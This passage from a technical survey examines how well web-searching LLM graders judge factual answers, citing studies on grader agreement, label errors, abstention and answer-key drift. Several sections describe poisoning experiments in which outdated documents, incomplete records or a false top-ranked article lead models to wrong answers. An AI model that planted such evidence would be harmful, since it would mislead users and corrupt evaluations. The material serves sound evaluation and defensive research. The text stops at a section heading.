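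Of their five datasets, Badshah and colleagues chose FreshQA to test for outdated knowledge, but it has no human labels in this study. They instead compared SAGE's verdicts with those GPT-4 gave using the stored answers. With GPT-4o-mini as SAGE's grader, the two agreed on 91%, 78% and 75% of the answers from the three models, up from 70%, 59% and 64% without search. Search clearly improved agreement, but GPT-4's verdicts match human judgments only imperfectly (the researchers estimate a κ of about 0.71).

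Agreement with human labels can also depend on the search service. Badshah and colleagues reran the AmbigQA test with the same grading model but different search services, and κ fell from 0.91 with Serper to 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. On HotpotQA, κ stayed between 0.67 and 0.71. An agreement figure for a web-searching grader therefore applies to one model with one search service at one time, and a tester who switches services can't assume it still holds.

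### A grader that passes most wrong answers

A single agreement figure can also hide which way a grader errs. The clearest example is *Know Or Not*, by Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025). They wrote 331 questions about Singapore's policies on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, and had GPT-4o answer them under ten combinations of instructions and document search. Each time, they withheld the entry containing the answer to see whether the model would decline to answer. It often answered anyway, which left roughly 2,000 answers to grade.

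GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the reference answer and rated it fully correct, partially correct or mostly incorrect. A version of Gemini with web search then graded the same answers without seeing the reference, and could label each one factual, not factual or uncertain.

| Label based on the reference answer | Gemini: factual | Gemini: not factual | Gemini: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 85.19% | 0.67% | 14.14% |
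| Partially correct | 89.03% | 0.84% | 10.13% |
| Mostly incorrect | 59.17% | 20.75% | 20.08% |

Gemini wrongly labeled 59.17% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. But when it labeled an answer as not factual, the answer was mostly incorrect 98.73% of the time.

This combination is close to the worst for producing a score. The published percentages imply that about 26% of the answers were at least partially correct, while Gemini labeled about 66% as factual. Excluding the uncertain cases would raise the score to about 81%. Counting "uncertain" as a fail instead gives a sensitivity of about 0.87 and a specificity of about 0.41. Under the formula from the previous section, a grader with these rates overstates any true score below about 82% and shrinks a true 10-point gap between two systems to less than 3 points. It could still be useful for picking out answers for a person to review.

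Even the 98.73% should not be carried over to a better system. It is so high partly because most of the answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are acceptable and Gemini makes errors at the same rates. Then only about 76% of its "not factual" labels would be right. (This is a rough estimate, since Gemini wrongly rejected only about four acceptable answers in the whole study.)

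The 59.17% is also uncertain because the labels came from GPT-4.1, which matched human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 206 answers. This doesn't change the result much, though. People agreed with GPT-4.1 on 92% of the answers it put in the lowest group, and even if Gemini was right to pass all of the other 8%, it still passed more than half of the truly bad answers.

The other reason is that the human labelers and the grader may have applied different standards. This seems to me a more serious problem for interpretation, or at least one that is harder to quantify.

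Foo and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to put an answer in the lowest group if it left out a deadline, an eligibility condition or anything else that could change what the reader does. An answer made up entirely of true statements can fail that test, even though a grader that searches the web for each statement would confirm them all. Some of the 59.17% is therefore incomplete advice rather than undetected falsehood, and the published figures don't separate the two.

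### Two verifiers reading the same evidence

In the studies so far, a grader could go wrong by finding the wrong pages or by misreading the right ones. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) isolates the second kind of error by holding the evidence constant. The researchers audited Reddit Answers, a feature that searches Reddit's discussions and writes a summary with quotations. They split some of the summaries into 2,000 claims and checked whether Reddit users' comments supported each one. They used no evidence from the open web, only three sets of comments: those that the summary quoted, those that it listed as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar comments from the retrieved discussions that it did not show.

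Two verifiers processed the same claims and comments. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both verifiers flagged the same 8.7% of claims as unsupported, and 31.1% were flagged by at least one.

These figures imply that the verifiers gave the same verdict on about 78% of the claims, compared with 72% for SAFE and the crowd workers. But most of that agreement comes from claims that both passed, and κ for the combined verdicts is only about 0.33. A tester would report that 71% of the claims have support using MiniCheck and 89% using GPT-4o-mini, an 18-point difference despite the 78% agreement.

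Agreement also fell as the evidence became less direct. κ was 0.42 for the quoted comments but 0.09, hardly better than chance, for comments that the summary did not show. A web-searching grader often works with similarly indirect evidence, because the pages it finds are on the right subject but were not written to support the claim.

Goyal and colleagues had no human labels for these claims and don't treat either verifier as correct. They regard the 8.7% as a conservative sign that some claims lack support. The true rate could still be lower, since both verifiers could reject the same well-supported claim. The ranking of subjects varied less between the verifiers than the rates did. Finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims with both, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

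### When the human labels are wrong

Human labels also contain mistakes, especially on difficult material. *DeepFact*, by researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, measured how many. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and education, and asked them to check sentences from AI-written reports on research questions the students had posed in their own specialties. Among these sentences, the researchers hid 143 whose correct labels they already knew. They had altered 120 of them to introduce an error and had confirmed the other 23 against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

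Working alone, the experts labeled 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly (60.8%). Of those sentences, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true, so the experts caught between 64 errors, if they recognized every true sentence, and 87, if they recognized none. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the errors, and most of their mistakes were false passes, as with Gemini and the policy questions. The 60.8% does not measure experts' accuracy on ordinary reports, because errors made up 84% of the hidden sentences but only about 27% of the rest of the test set.

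The researchers' remedy, *audit-then-score*, allows the labels to be revised. The benchmark stores a label and a written reason for every claim. When a grader under test disagrees with a stored label, it submits its own label with evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and replaces the stored label if the new argument is stronger. The benchmark then scores the grader against the revised labels.

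The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each using a stronger grader. Their accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of annotators' time. About two thirds of the experts' effort went into the initial labeling, because each round left fewer disputes to settle.

The first audit round shows how the gain came about. The experts had mislabeled 40 hidden sentences that the grader labeled correctly, and they corrected 32 of them. On another 23 sentences, the experts were right and the grader was wrong. The experts kept their labels on 19 of these and wrongly changed them on 4. Both were wrong on 16 sentences, and all 16 labels stayed wrong. The method is weakest on this last group because a grader that makes the same mistake as the expert usually doesn't dispute the label, so only a better grader in a later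 round can expose the error.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the graders' arguments, because the experts went over the same claims four times and rechecking alone might have helped them. A comparison group that rechecked its own labels without the graders' arguments would have settled this.

If an auditor keeps reading arguments from one system, the benchmark may come to reward that system's style of reasoning and choice of sources. *DeepFact* acknowledges this risk, and its own results give some reason to take it seriously. The graders in the second and third rounds were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, which then scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5 on the labels it had helped to revise. The best competing system scored 69.1%. But SmolAgents, which supplied the arguments in the first round, scored only 68.8%, so supplying arguments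 doesn't guarantee a high score.

The hidden sentences offer some protection against revisions that make the benchmark worse. The researchers fixed these sentences' labels before any grader saw them, so accuracy on them should fall if the benchmark gets worse. But most of the hidden sentences contain planted errors, and labels on ordinary claims could drift without affecting that accuracy. The researchers therefore also plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark once revisions have changed more than about 5% of the verdicts. These expert audits will matter more in future because the researchers intend to let AI agents do most of the auditing.

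SAFE had an accuracy of only 55.9% on this benchmark, and it was too strict where Gemini was too lenient. It passed only 40.6% of the supported sentences. About 60% of the sentences were supported, but SAFE would have reported a score of roughly one third. Search snippets seldom contain the evidence for technical claims, and one unsupported part was enough to fail a whole sentence. The leniency found in *Know Or Not* therefore doesn't apply to web-searching graders in general. The direction of the bias depends on the claims, the grader's default when it finds nothing, and how the tester combines the verdicts.

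The researchers also reviewed cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in older datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had labeled, they gave 30 disputed claims to new experts, who saw neither label and could use search engines and language models. The new experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of them. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a review of the disagreements raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. As with SAFE, the reviews covered only disagreements, so they could raise the estimate but not lower it.

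One of the SciFact cases shows that a label can also become outdated. Based on a 2011 study, the dataset marks as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2024 study with a longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Whether the grader or the label is right depends on the as-of date and on whether the two studies measured the same thing.

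### Letting the grader abstain

Even if neither graders nor labels are fully reliable, a tester can stop the grader from giving verdicts when it is unsure. Many graders already have an "uncertain" option, but the model decides when to use it, and that decision isn't tied to an error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead uses labeled data to set the cutoff for abstaining.

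The grader first judges the answer from memory. Its uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", so 99% for either one means low uncertainty and 55% means high uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold *t*₁, the grader returns its verdict. Otherwise it searches the web with the original question, reads the top three results and judges again. If the uncertainty is now below a second threshold *t*₂, it returns the new verdict. If not, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

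To choose the thresholds, the tester runs the grader on answers with known labels. For any pair (*t*₁, *t*₂), let *m* be the number of verdicts the grader would return and *w* the number that are wrong. The observed error rate is *w* ÷ *m*, but the true rate could be higher if the sample contained unusually few errors by chance. The method therefore calculates an upper limit, which is the highest true error rate at which a sample of *m* verdicts would contain *w* or fewer errors 5% of the time. It then selects the pair that yields the most verdicts while keeping this limit at or below the tester's maximum acceptable error rate.

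Suppose the maximum acceptable error rate is 20%. With 80 errors in 500 verdicts, the observed rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, so the thresholds are acceptable. With 8 errors in 50 verdicts, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is about 27%, so the tester would have to look for stricter thresholds or label more answers.

For a fixed pair of thresholds, the tester can then be 95% confident that the true error rate among returned verdicts is no higher than the limit. This mathematical guarantee holds for weak graders as well as strong ones, though weak graders abstain more often. It requires that the labeled answers and the new ones come from the same population, and that the search behave the same way for both. Trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, because some pair may look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter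 variant that corrects for this.

They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, repeatedly using half for calibration and half for testing. The average error rate stayed at or below the chosen maximum for every combination of dataset, grader and answering model. The same was true in a smaller test that used search results collected about three months later.

The benefit of searching shows up in *coverage*, the share of answers that receive a verdict. On NQ-Open, with a maximum error rate of 20%, the model Qwen3-8B could grade only 7% of its own answers from memory. With the search step, coverage rose to 82%. The gain was smaller when it graded answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where coverage went from 22% to 47%. Both figures depend heavily on how much error the tester will accept:

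| Answers graded by Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open | 5% maximum | 10% maximum | 15% maximum | 20% maximum | 25% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 24% | 82% | 100% |
| From Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 10% | 25% | 47% | 73% |

A 20% error rate is high for a grader, and at 10% almost all of the improvement disappears. The other graders in the study, all fairly small models, also covered few NQ-Open answers at a 10% error rate, no more than 20% for either model. A stronger grader would presumably do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

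In the main experiments, a model labeled each answer by comparing it with a stored reference answer, so the "error" that the guarantee bounds is disagreement with that model. If the stored answers are out of date, a grader can stay within the bound by relying on the same outdated information. The same mathematics would apply to reliable human labels, and the result would be more meaningful.

The bound also doesn't show which kind of error the grader makes. If 20% of the returned verdicts are wrong and every error is a false pass, the score for those answers is 20 points too high. The answers that receive a verdict are also not a random sample. A grader may abstain mostly on obscure or very recent facts, so two systems' scores could be based on different kinds of questions. To score the full test, someone still has to grade the answers on which the grader abstained.

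For time-sensitive questions, the most awkward part is the threshold for answering from memory. A model that learned in training that Ingrid Vale runs Norrland Pumps may have high confidence in that answer and mark "Tomas Reke" wrong without searching, even if Reke has since replaced her. Calibration can guard against this only if the labeled answers include recent changes about as often as the real test does and the labels are up to date.

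## Controlled experiments with missing, outdated or false evidence

Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels shows how often the grader is wrong but seldom why, because the facts, pages and search results all vary from one answer to the next. An experimenter can instead keep the question fixed and change only the evidence, for example by removing a page, supplying an old version of it or placing a false page first in the search results.

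Only some of these experiments test graders; in the others, the model writes the answer itself. A grader sees an answer before it reads any evidence, which could alert it to a conflict or mislead it. Experiments on answer writing can therefore identify weaknesses that a grader built on the same model may share, but they cannot measure how strongly those weaknesses would affect its verdicts.

### When the reference answer conflicts with memory

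A grading model that learned in training that Ingrid Vale is the chief executive of Norrland Pumps may reject the answer "Tomas Reke" even when that is the stored reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as graders when the reference answer conflicted with what they had learned.

They took questions from four datasets and swapped each reference answer for a wrong one. For a question about goalkeepers, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or with Joyce John II, a randomly drawn name that belongs to no footballer. Each grader then marked two answers, one matching the original reference and the other matching the swapped one. Its task was to grade against the reference it received, so it should have accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference, even though that answer was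 false.

Many graders did not follow the swapped reference. With random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The typical error was to reject an answer that agreed with the reference. Rejecting every answer would give 50%, so Llama must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference. Accuracy barely changed when the swapped reference agreed with the grader's own belief, which suggests that memory caused the errors rather than difficulty with the task. Worked examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

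GPT-5, however, lost less than 3 points on every dataset, so the loss depends heavily on the grader. On FreshQA, GPT-4o lost 32.8 points with random swaps but only 8.4 with plausible ones. When a maintainer updates an answer key, the new answer is usually plausible, such as the name of a new chief executive, so the smaller loss is probably closer to what happens in practice. The experiment tests grading directly, but only with a stored answer. It doesn't show whether a web page would override the grader's memory more or less often than a reference answer does.

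### Forty-eight replaced internet standards

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (November 2026) gave graders evidence with a known gap. The only error they tested was citing a document that a newer one has replaced.

They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which and when, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. From this index the researchers drew 48 replacements. Every question asks which document specifies a given subject as of a given date, and every answer cites one document. For each replacement they wrote one wrong answer and matched it with three correct ones:

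| Answer | What it cites | Correct? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The replaced document | No | Whether the grader catches the error |
| Control | The new document | Yes | Whether the grader accepts a current citation |
| Date control | The replaced document, for a date before the new one existed | Yes | Whether the grader rejects old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy | An older document from another pair, which a newer one updates but does not replace | Yes | Whether the grader rejects any document that has a newer relative |

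The grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement. It had to infer whether the newer document had replaced the older one. In most conditions it also received a line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status. A fault counted as caught only if the grader gave the replacement as its reason.

With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three graders caught all of them. A simple lookup in the record would perform as well. The researchers then removed half the links at random, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each grader caught.

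| Grader | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The wording "no replacement recorded" hardly helped, although it is literally true, so an omission can mislead a grader as much as a false statement. Gemini's replies raised no objection to any of the 23 faulty answers it missed, and the other graders' replies almost never objected to the ones they missed.

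The reply format may account for some of the unreported disagreements. In a follow-up, the researchers added a code for reporting that the record and the texts disagree. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none.

The warning restored nearly all the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its earlier level, though it had lost only eight catches, too few for a statistically clear result. Gemma recovered only five of its thirteen lost catches. The warning also brought back the false alarms. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each grader wrongly flagged.

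| Grader | Texts only | Incomplete record | Unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy, so a grader that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had no reason to flag more decoys after the warning. Instead, the warning seems to have made three of the graders ignore the record and go back to judging from the texts.

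Trusting the record was not unreasonable, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, since nothing in the original prompt suggested that it had gaps. Whether a record helps depends on how complete it is. If the graders kept catching listed and unlisted replacements at the rates in this experiment, GPT-5.5 would need a record with about 93% of all replacements to catch as many faults with it as without it. The figure is about 89% for Gemini, 67% for Gemma and 63% for Claude. (These are rough estimates that ignore the benefit of fewer false alarms.)

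Removing a second random set of links gave similar results. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. Half of these links had also been removed the first time, so this is only partly new evidence. But in a pilot with a different set of missing links, Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches. The drop in catches is therefore well established for these graders, but how they rank is still uncertain.

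Claude wrongly flagged three date controls when it had only the texts, and the other graders flagged none. In the pilot, however, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of 48 date controls. It was objecting to old documents whatever the date, and its catch rate alone would have made it look like one of the better graders. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

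Even when graders caught replacements from the texts alone, they may have relied on similar titles. Every decoy that a grader flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When a replacement had a clearly different title, Claude caught only 7 of 15 and Gemma only 2. Standards often keep their titles when they are revised, but a news report about Tomas Reke's appointment may look nothing like the company page that names Ingrid Vale.

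These results are about grading rather than writing, so they apply directly here. They don't cover search, because the researchers supplied both documents. On the live web, the incomplete record could be a company register or an encyclopedia's list of office-holders, and the grader might never find the newer page that contradicts it.

### Finding the evidence and using it

To measure how much verdicts depend on the search, Pavlíček and colleagues had one small model judge the same 293 claims, much as a grader does, against two kinds of collection. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. One kind of collection held only the evidence that human annotators had selected. The other held all of Wikipedia for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and a large set of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

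The table divides the errors on claims that had reference evidence, using a single search per claim.

| Where the process failed | Selected evidence | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| Found, but not passed on to the model | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Technical failure | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| All evidence passed on, wrong verdict | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
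| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to access, nearly all errors came from judgement or from the automatic checks that followed it. In the full collections, evidence was missing in almost three quarters of the errors, but its absence did not necessarily cause them, since another page could have settled the claim. For AVeriTeC, the full-collection figures also show only whether the search reached the cited pages, not whether it found the right passage.

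Search control, which means deciding what to look up next and when to stop, has no separate row in the table. The researchers tested it by changing the search procedure while keeping the model that gave the verdict. One procedure planned several questions before searching. In the full collections, it gave the model different evidence for about four claims in five, but it found all the reference evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. About as many correct verdicts became wrong as wrong ones became correct. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches made almost nine model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points below a single search, a difference that could easily be chance. The model also gave a different verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when it received exactly the same input a second time.

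For graders, the claims that the evidence could not settle may be the most revealing. The two Wikipedia datasets contain 65 claims with the label "not enough information". With the selected evidence, where most of these claims had no page on their subject, the model correctly declined to decide on 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia available, it declined on only 14, and nearly all of its errors were definite verdicts. It could abstain when it found nothing, but seldom when it found something related. A search of the live web almost always finds something related, which may be part of the reason Gemini passed so many wrong answers in *Know Or Not*. (The researchers did not check whether any of the additional verdicts had good support.)

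The most damaging automatic check triggered a second review whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. In one case, the program mistook "states" for a verb of speaking in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states". On AVeriTeC, the checks together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

A larger model would not necessarily have judged better. The researchers gave ten models identical evidence for 215 claims with a definite label. The models were undecided on between 8% and 38% of the claims, and the small model from the main experiment was undecided least often.

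In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (October 2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about where errors arise. They used 144 questions about fast-changing facts, and the models wrote answers rather than grading them. For each failure, the researchers checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then had the model answer again with only the correct documents, and once more with those documents mixed in among the other search results. If the model succeeded with only the correct documents but failed with the mixed set, they attributed the failure to distraction.

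For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a problem after the search and 27.8% involved a problem with the search itself. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. A single failure can involve both kinds of problem.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues tested much stronger models and supplied any missing documents before the final rerun, which can expose a weakness that didn't contribute to the original failure. Their results also depend heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with OpenAI's search, 48.6% with no search, and 41.0% with the search service Tavily. Which part of a grader is weaker probably also depends on the model and search service the tester combines.

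The same study shows how quickly answer keys for such questions go out of date. The researchers checked the reference answers by hand before assigning blame. When they found an error in the key or its sources, the answer had changed in 76% of cases, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the reference answer.

### Snippets and opened pages

Like SAFE, a model with a search tool may judge from snippets without opening a page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied the consequences using facts that had changed after the models' training, including athletes' clubs, company revenues and drug labels. They gave seven model configurations the same ten saved search results for each fact and let them decide whether to open any of the pages. In most tasks the models wrote an answer or found a source, but in some they judged whether a statement was accurate,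 which is close to grading a claim.

The models gave outdated answers in 6.4% of cases where they opened no page (87 of 1,366) and 1.3% of cases where they opened a page and cited it (8 of 632).

The models chose when to read the page, so this comparison does not prove that reading it prevents the error. Qwen3-8b, the least accurate model, opened no page in 76% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. Part may also reflect the subject, since 20.2% of the open models' snippet-only answers about sports were outdated, far above the average.

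A smaller experiment controlled what the models read. It used 50 statements that each named an athlete's former club, so the right verdict was always "inaccurate". The table shows how many of these outdated statements each model accepted.

| Model | No evidence | Search results, pages available to open | Relevant page already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
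| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma made all 14 of its errors without opening a page, and made none when it had the page. Qwen accepted almost nothing without evidence but accepted a third of the statements after searching, perhaps because it found something in the results to agree with. Each of these errors would be a false pass in a test. Because the task is so similar to grading, this result should carry over to graders better than the 6.4%, at least to those built on similarly small models.

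OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna made the same mistake on August 8, 2026, when it checked the statement that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the statement, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1. Luna still got 97.5% of such checks right with its own search tool. Across all tasks, it opened no page in more than half of its searches.

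Snippets are evidently enough for many facts. Among the sports facts, 72% had the current club in at least one snippet, but 70% had the old club in one, so the model often had to choose between them. Only 8% of drug labels had their current wording in a snippet, so a grader can rarely check the wording without opening the label.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

Opening a page does not help if the page is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. In one, from 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision that had led courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

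The models in this study wrote answers. The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then added one genuine but outdated document and measured the

poisoning rate = (answers that became wrong) ÷ (answers that were correct without the document).

The rate was 37% for a Qwen model and 30% for a Llama model when a neutral heading gave the document's year. It rose to 75% and 66% when the models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. GPT-5.5 knew the current answer to at least 92% of the questions, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when shown one outdated document. The models could use evidence, since they followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but they didn't distinguish current evidence from old evidence.

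The researchers also tested whether dates help. For 50 reversals, they kept the old document and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. This change alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

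The weak effect of dates is partly understandable. A page from March 1 that names Vale can't show that she left on March 9, so a grader given both the page's date and the as-of date still lacks the fact it needs. In the test with internet standards, the graders also had the newer document, and they handled the dates almost perfectly. To get a grader to respect an as-of date, a tester should therefore probably supply evidence of when the old information stopped being true, as well as the dates.

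If graders behave like these writers, an outdated page will make them mark correct answers wrong. The risk may be greatest when they are told to rely only on the evidence, since a similar instruction doubled the poisoning rates. But the agent's answer could also help, because a grader checking "Reke" that finds Vale's name on a page has a reason to search again, which a model writing from scratch lacks. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

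Ranking the evidence by both relevance and recency before the model read it lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could make the ranking favor outdated documents.

### False pages among the results

Outdated pages are not the hardest kind of misleading evidence. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models a fixed set of documents for each of their 144 questions and varied what surrounded the correct ones. The total amount of text stayed roughly the same whenever they added misleading documents. GPT-5.4-mini, which again wrote answers rather than grading them, scored as follows:

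| Documents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the correct documents | 70.8% |
| Outdated documents added | 64.6% |
| Outdated documents and ones that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| False documents and old ones with new dates also included, sources visible | 43.1% |
| The same documents with sources hidden | 34.0% |

The model relied heavily on labels. When the researchers swapped the sources of true and false documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of current and outdated documents lowered it by 7.3 points. The invented sources had deliberately suspicious names, so real misinformation may be harder to recognize. With sources visible, having the model first judge each document and discard the bad ones raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. A grader could do the same, although it would add to the cost.

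In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Agents searched these webs and wrote short answers to 587 questions, ten times each. In half of the runs, the researchers changed a single search result, placing a plausible but false article at the top of the first search.

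| Agent | Normal results | One false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The true articles were still available, and the agents had up to 100 rounds to find them. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before, averaging 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5. The agents remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

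The false article was either ranked first or absent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ranking. The same article ranked fifth might have done nearly as much damage or almost none. On the real web, an agent might also reject some false pages by using knowledge from training, which the design deliberately excludes.

The effect of a false page on grading depends on who reads it. If only the agent reads it, the grader can catch the error. If only the grader reads it, the grader may fail a correct answer. If both read it, the grader may pass a wrong answer, and the verdict will show no sign of the error. Both are more likely to read the same false page if they use the same search engine, so Shah and Ozgur's result is a reason to give the grader a different one.

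### From laboratory conditions to the real web

Each of these experiments fixes how often the model meets bad evidence. Shah and colleagues removed half of the links, Ahmed and colleagues supplied an outdated document every time, and Shah and Ozgur put a false article first in every run of one condition. The results measure how much damage such evidence does when it appears, which is only half of what a tester needs to know. The loss across a whole test is roughly

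loss = (share of questions with such evidence) × (loss on those questions).

GPT-5 lost 46.9 points when the first result was false. If the first result were false on 1% of a test's questions, with the same loss on each, the overall score would drop by about half a point, compared with more than nine points at 20%. The experiments can't show which rate is closer to reality.

These experiments also can't show which questions would be affected. Shah and colleagues removed links at random, but real records tend to fail in patterns, such as lacking the latest changes. Walters and colleagues used real search results, but only for facts that had recently changed, so their rates are a poor guide to an ordinary set of questions. Measured rates of change on the web supply part of the missing information, and the rest depends on how often a grader's search returns the old page instead of the new one.

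## Repeated measurements of how answers, pages and search results change

How often a grader encounters outdated evidence depends on how quickly facts change, pages change or disappear, and search results shift. Researchers have measured all three, but usually in separate studies. Few studies followed the same items over many dates. Most compared two dates, and some checked once and used an archive to work out what had been there before.

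### Outdated answers in five benchmarks

*When Benchmarks Age* measured how many stored answers in five widely used benchmarks had gone out of date. The researchers had a model pick out the time-sensitive questions, then searched the web for a current answer to each on July 18 and 19, 2025. The search began with Wikipedia. More than three quarters of the time, that didn't settle the question, so a model split it into parts and searched Google, up to 15 times.

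The *drift score* compares the two sets of answers:

drift score = (time-sensitive questions whose stored answer differs from the answer found) ÷ (all time-sensitive questions).

SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, but the current answer is India. An agent that answers "India" is therefore wrongly marked incorrect. The *misleading rate* is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model's answer matches the newly found answer but not the stored one. It depends on the model as well as the answer key, because a model that still answers "China" is marked correct.

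| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 11–22% |

The scores don't simply rise with age. Natural Questions has the lowest, although it is four years older than SelfAware. (SelfAware takes some of its questions from older datasets, so its release date makes them look newer than they are.)

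Both rates cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a full benchmark is much smaller. GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on Natural Questions, 24%, but this lowered its score on the whole benchmark by only about 2.5 points. An outdated answer key also produces false passes when a model gives the old answer. Subtracting those reduces the net loss to about 1.3 points.

Outdated answers can distort comparisons between models even more. On TriviaQA's roughly 250 time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9 points higher than Ministral 8B when graded against the stored answers, but 3 points lower when graded against the newly found ones.

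### How much of the measured drift is real

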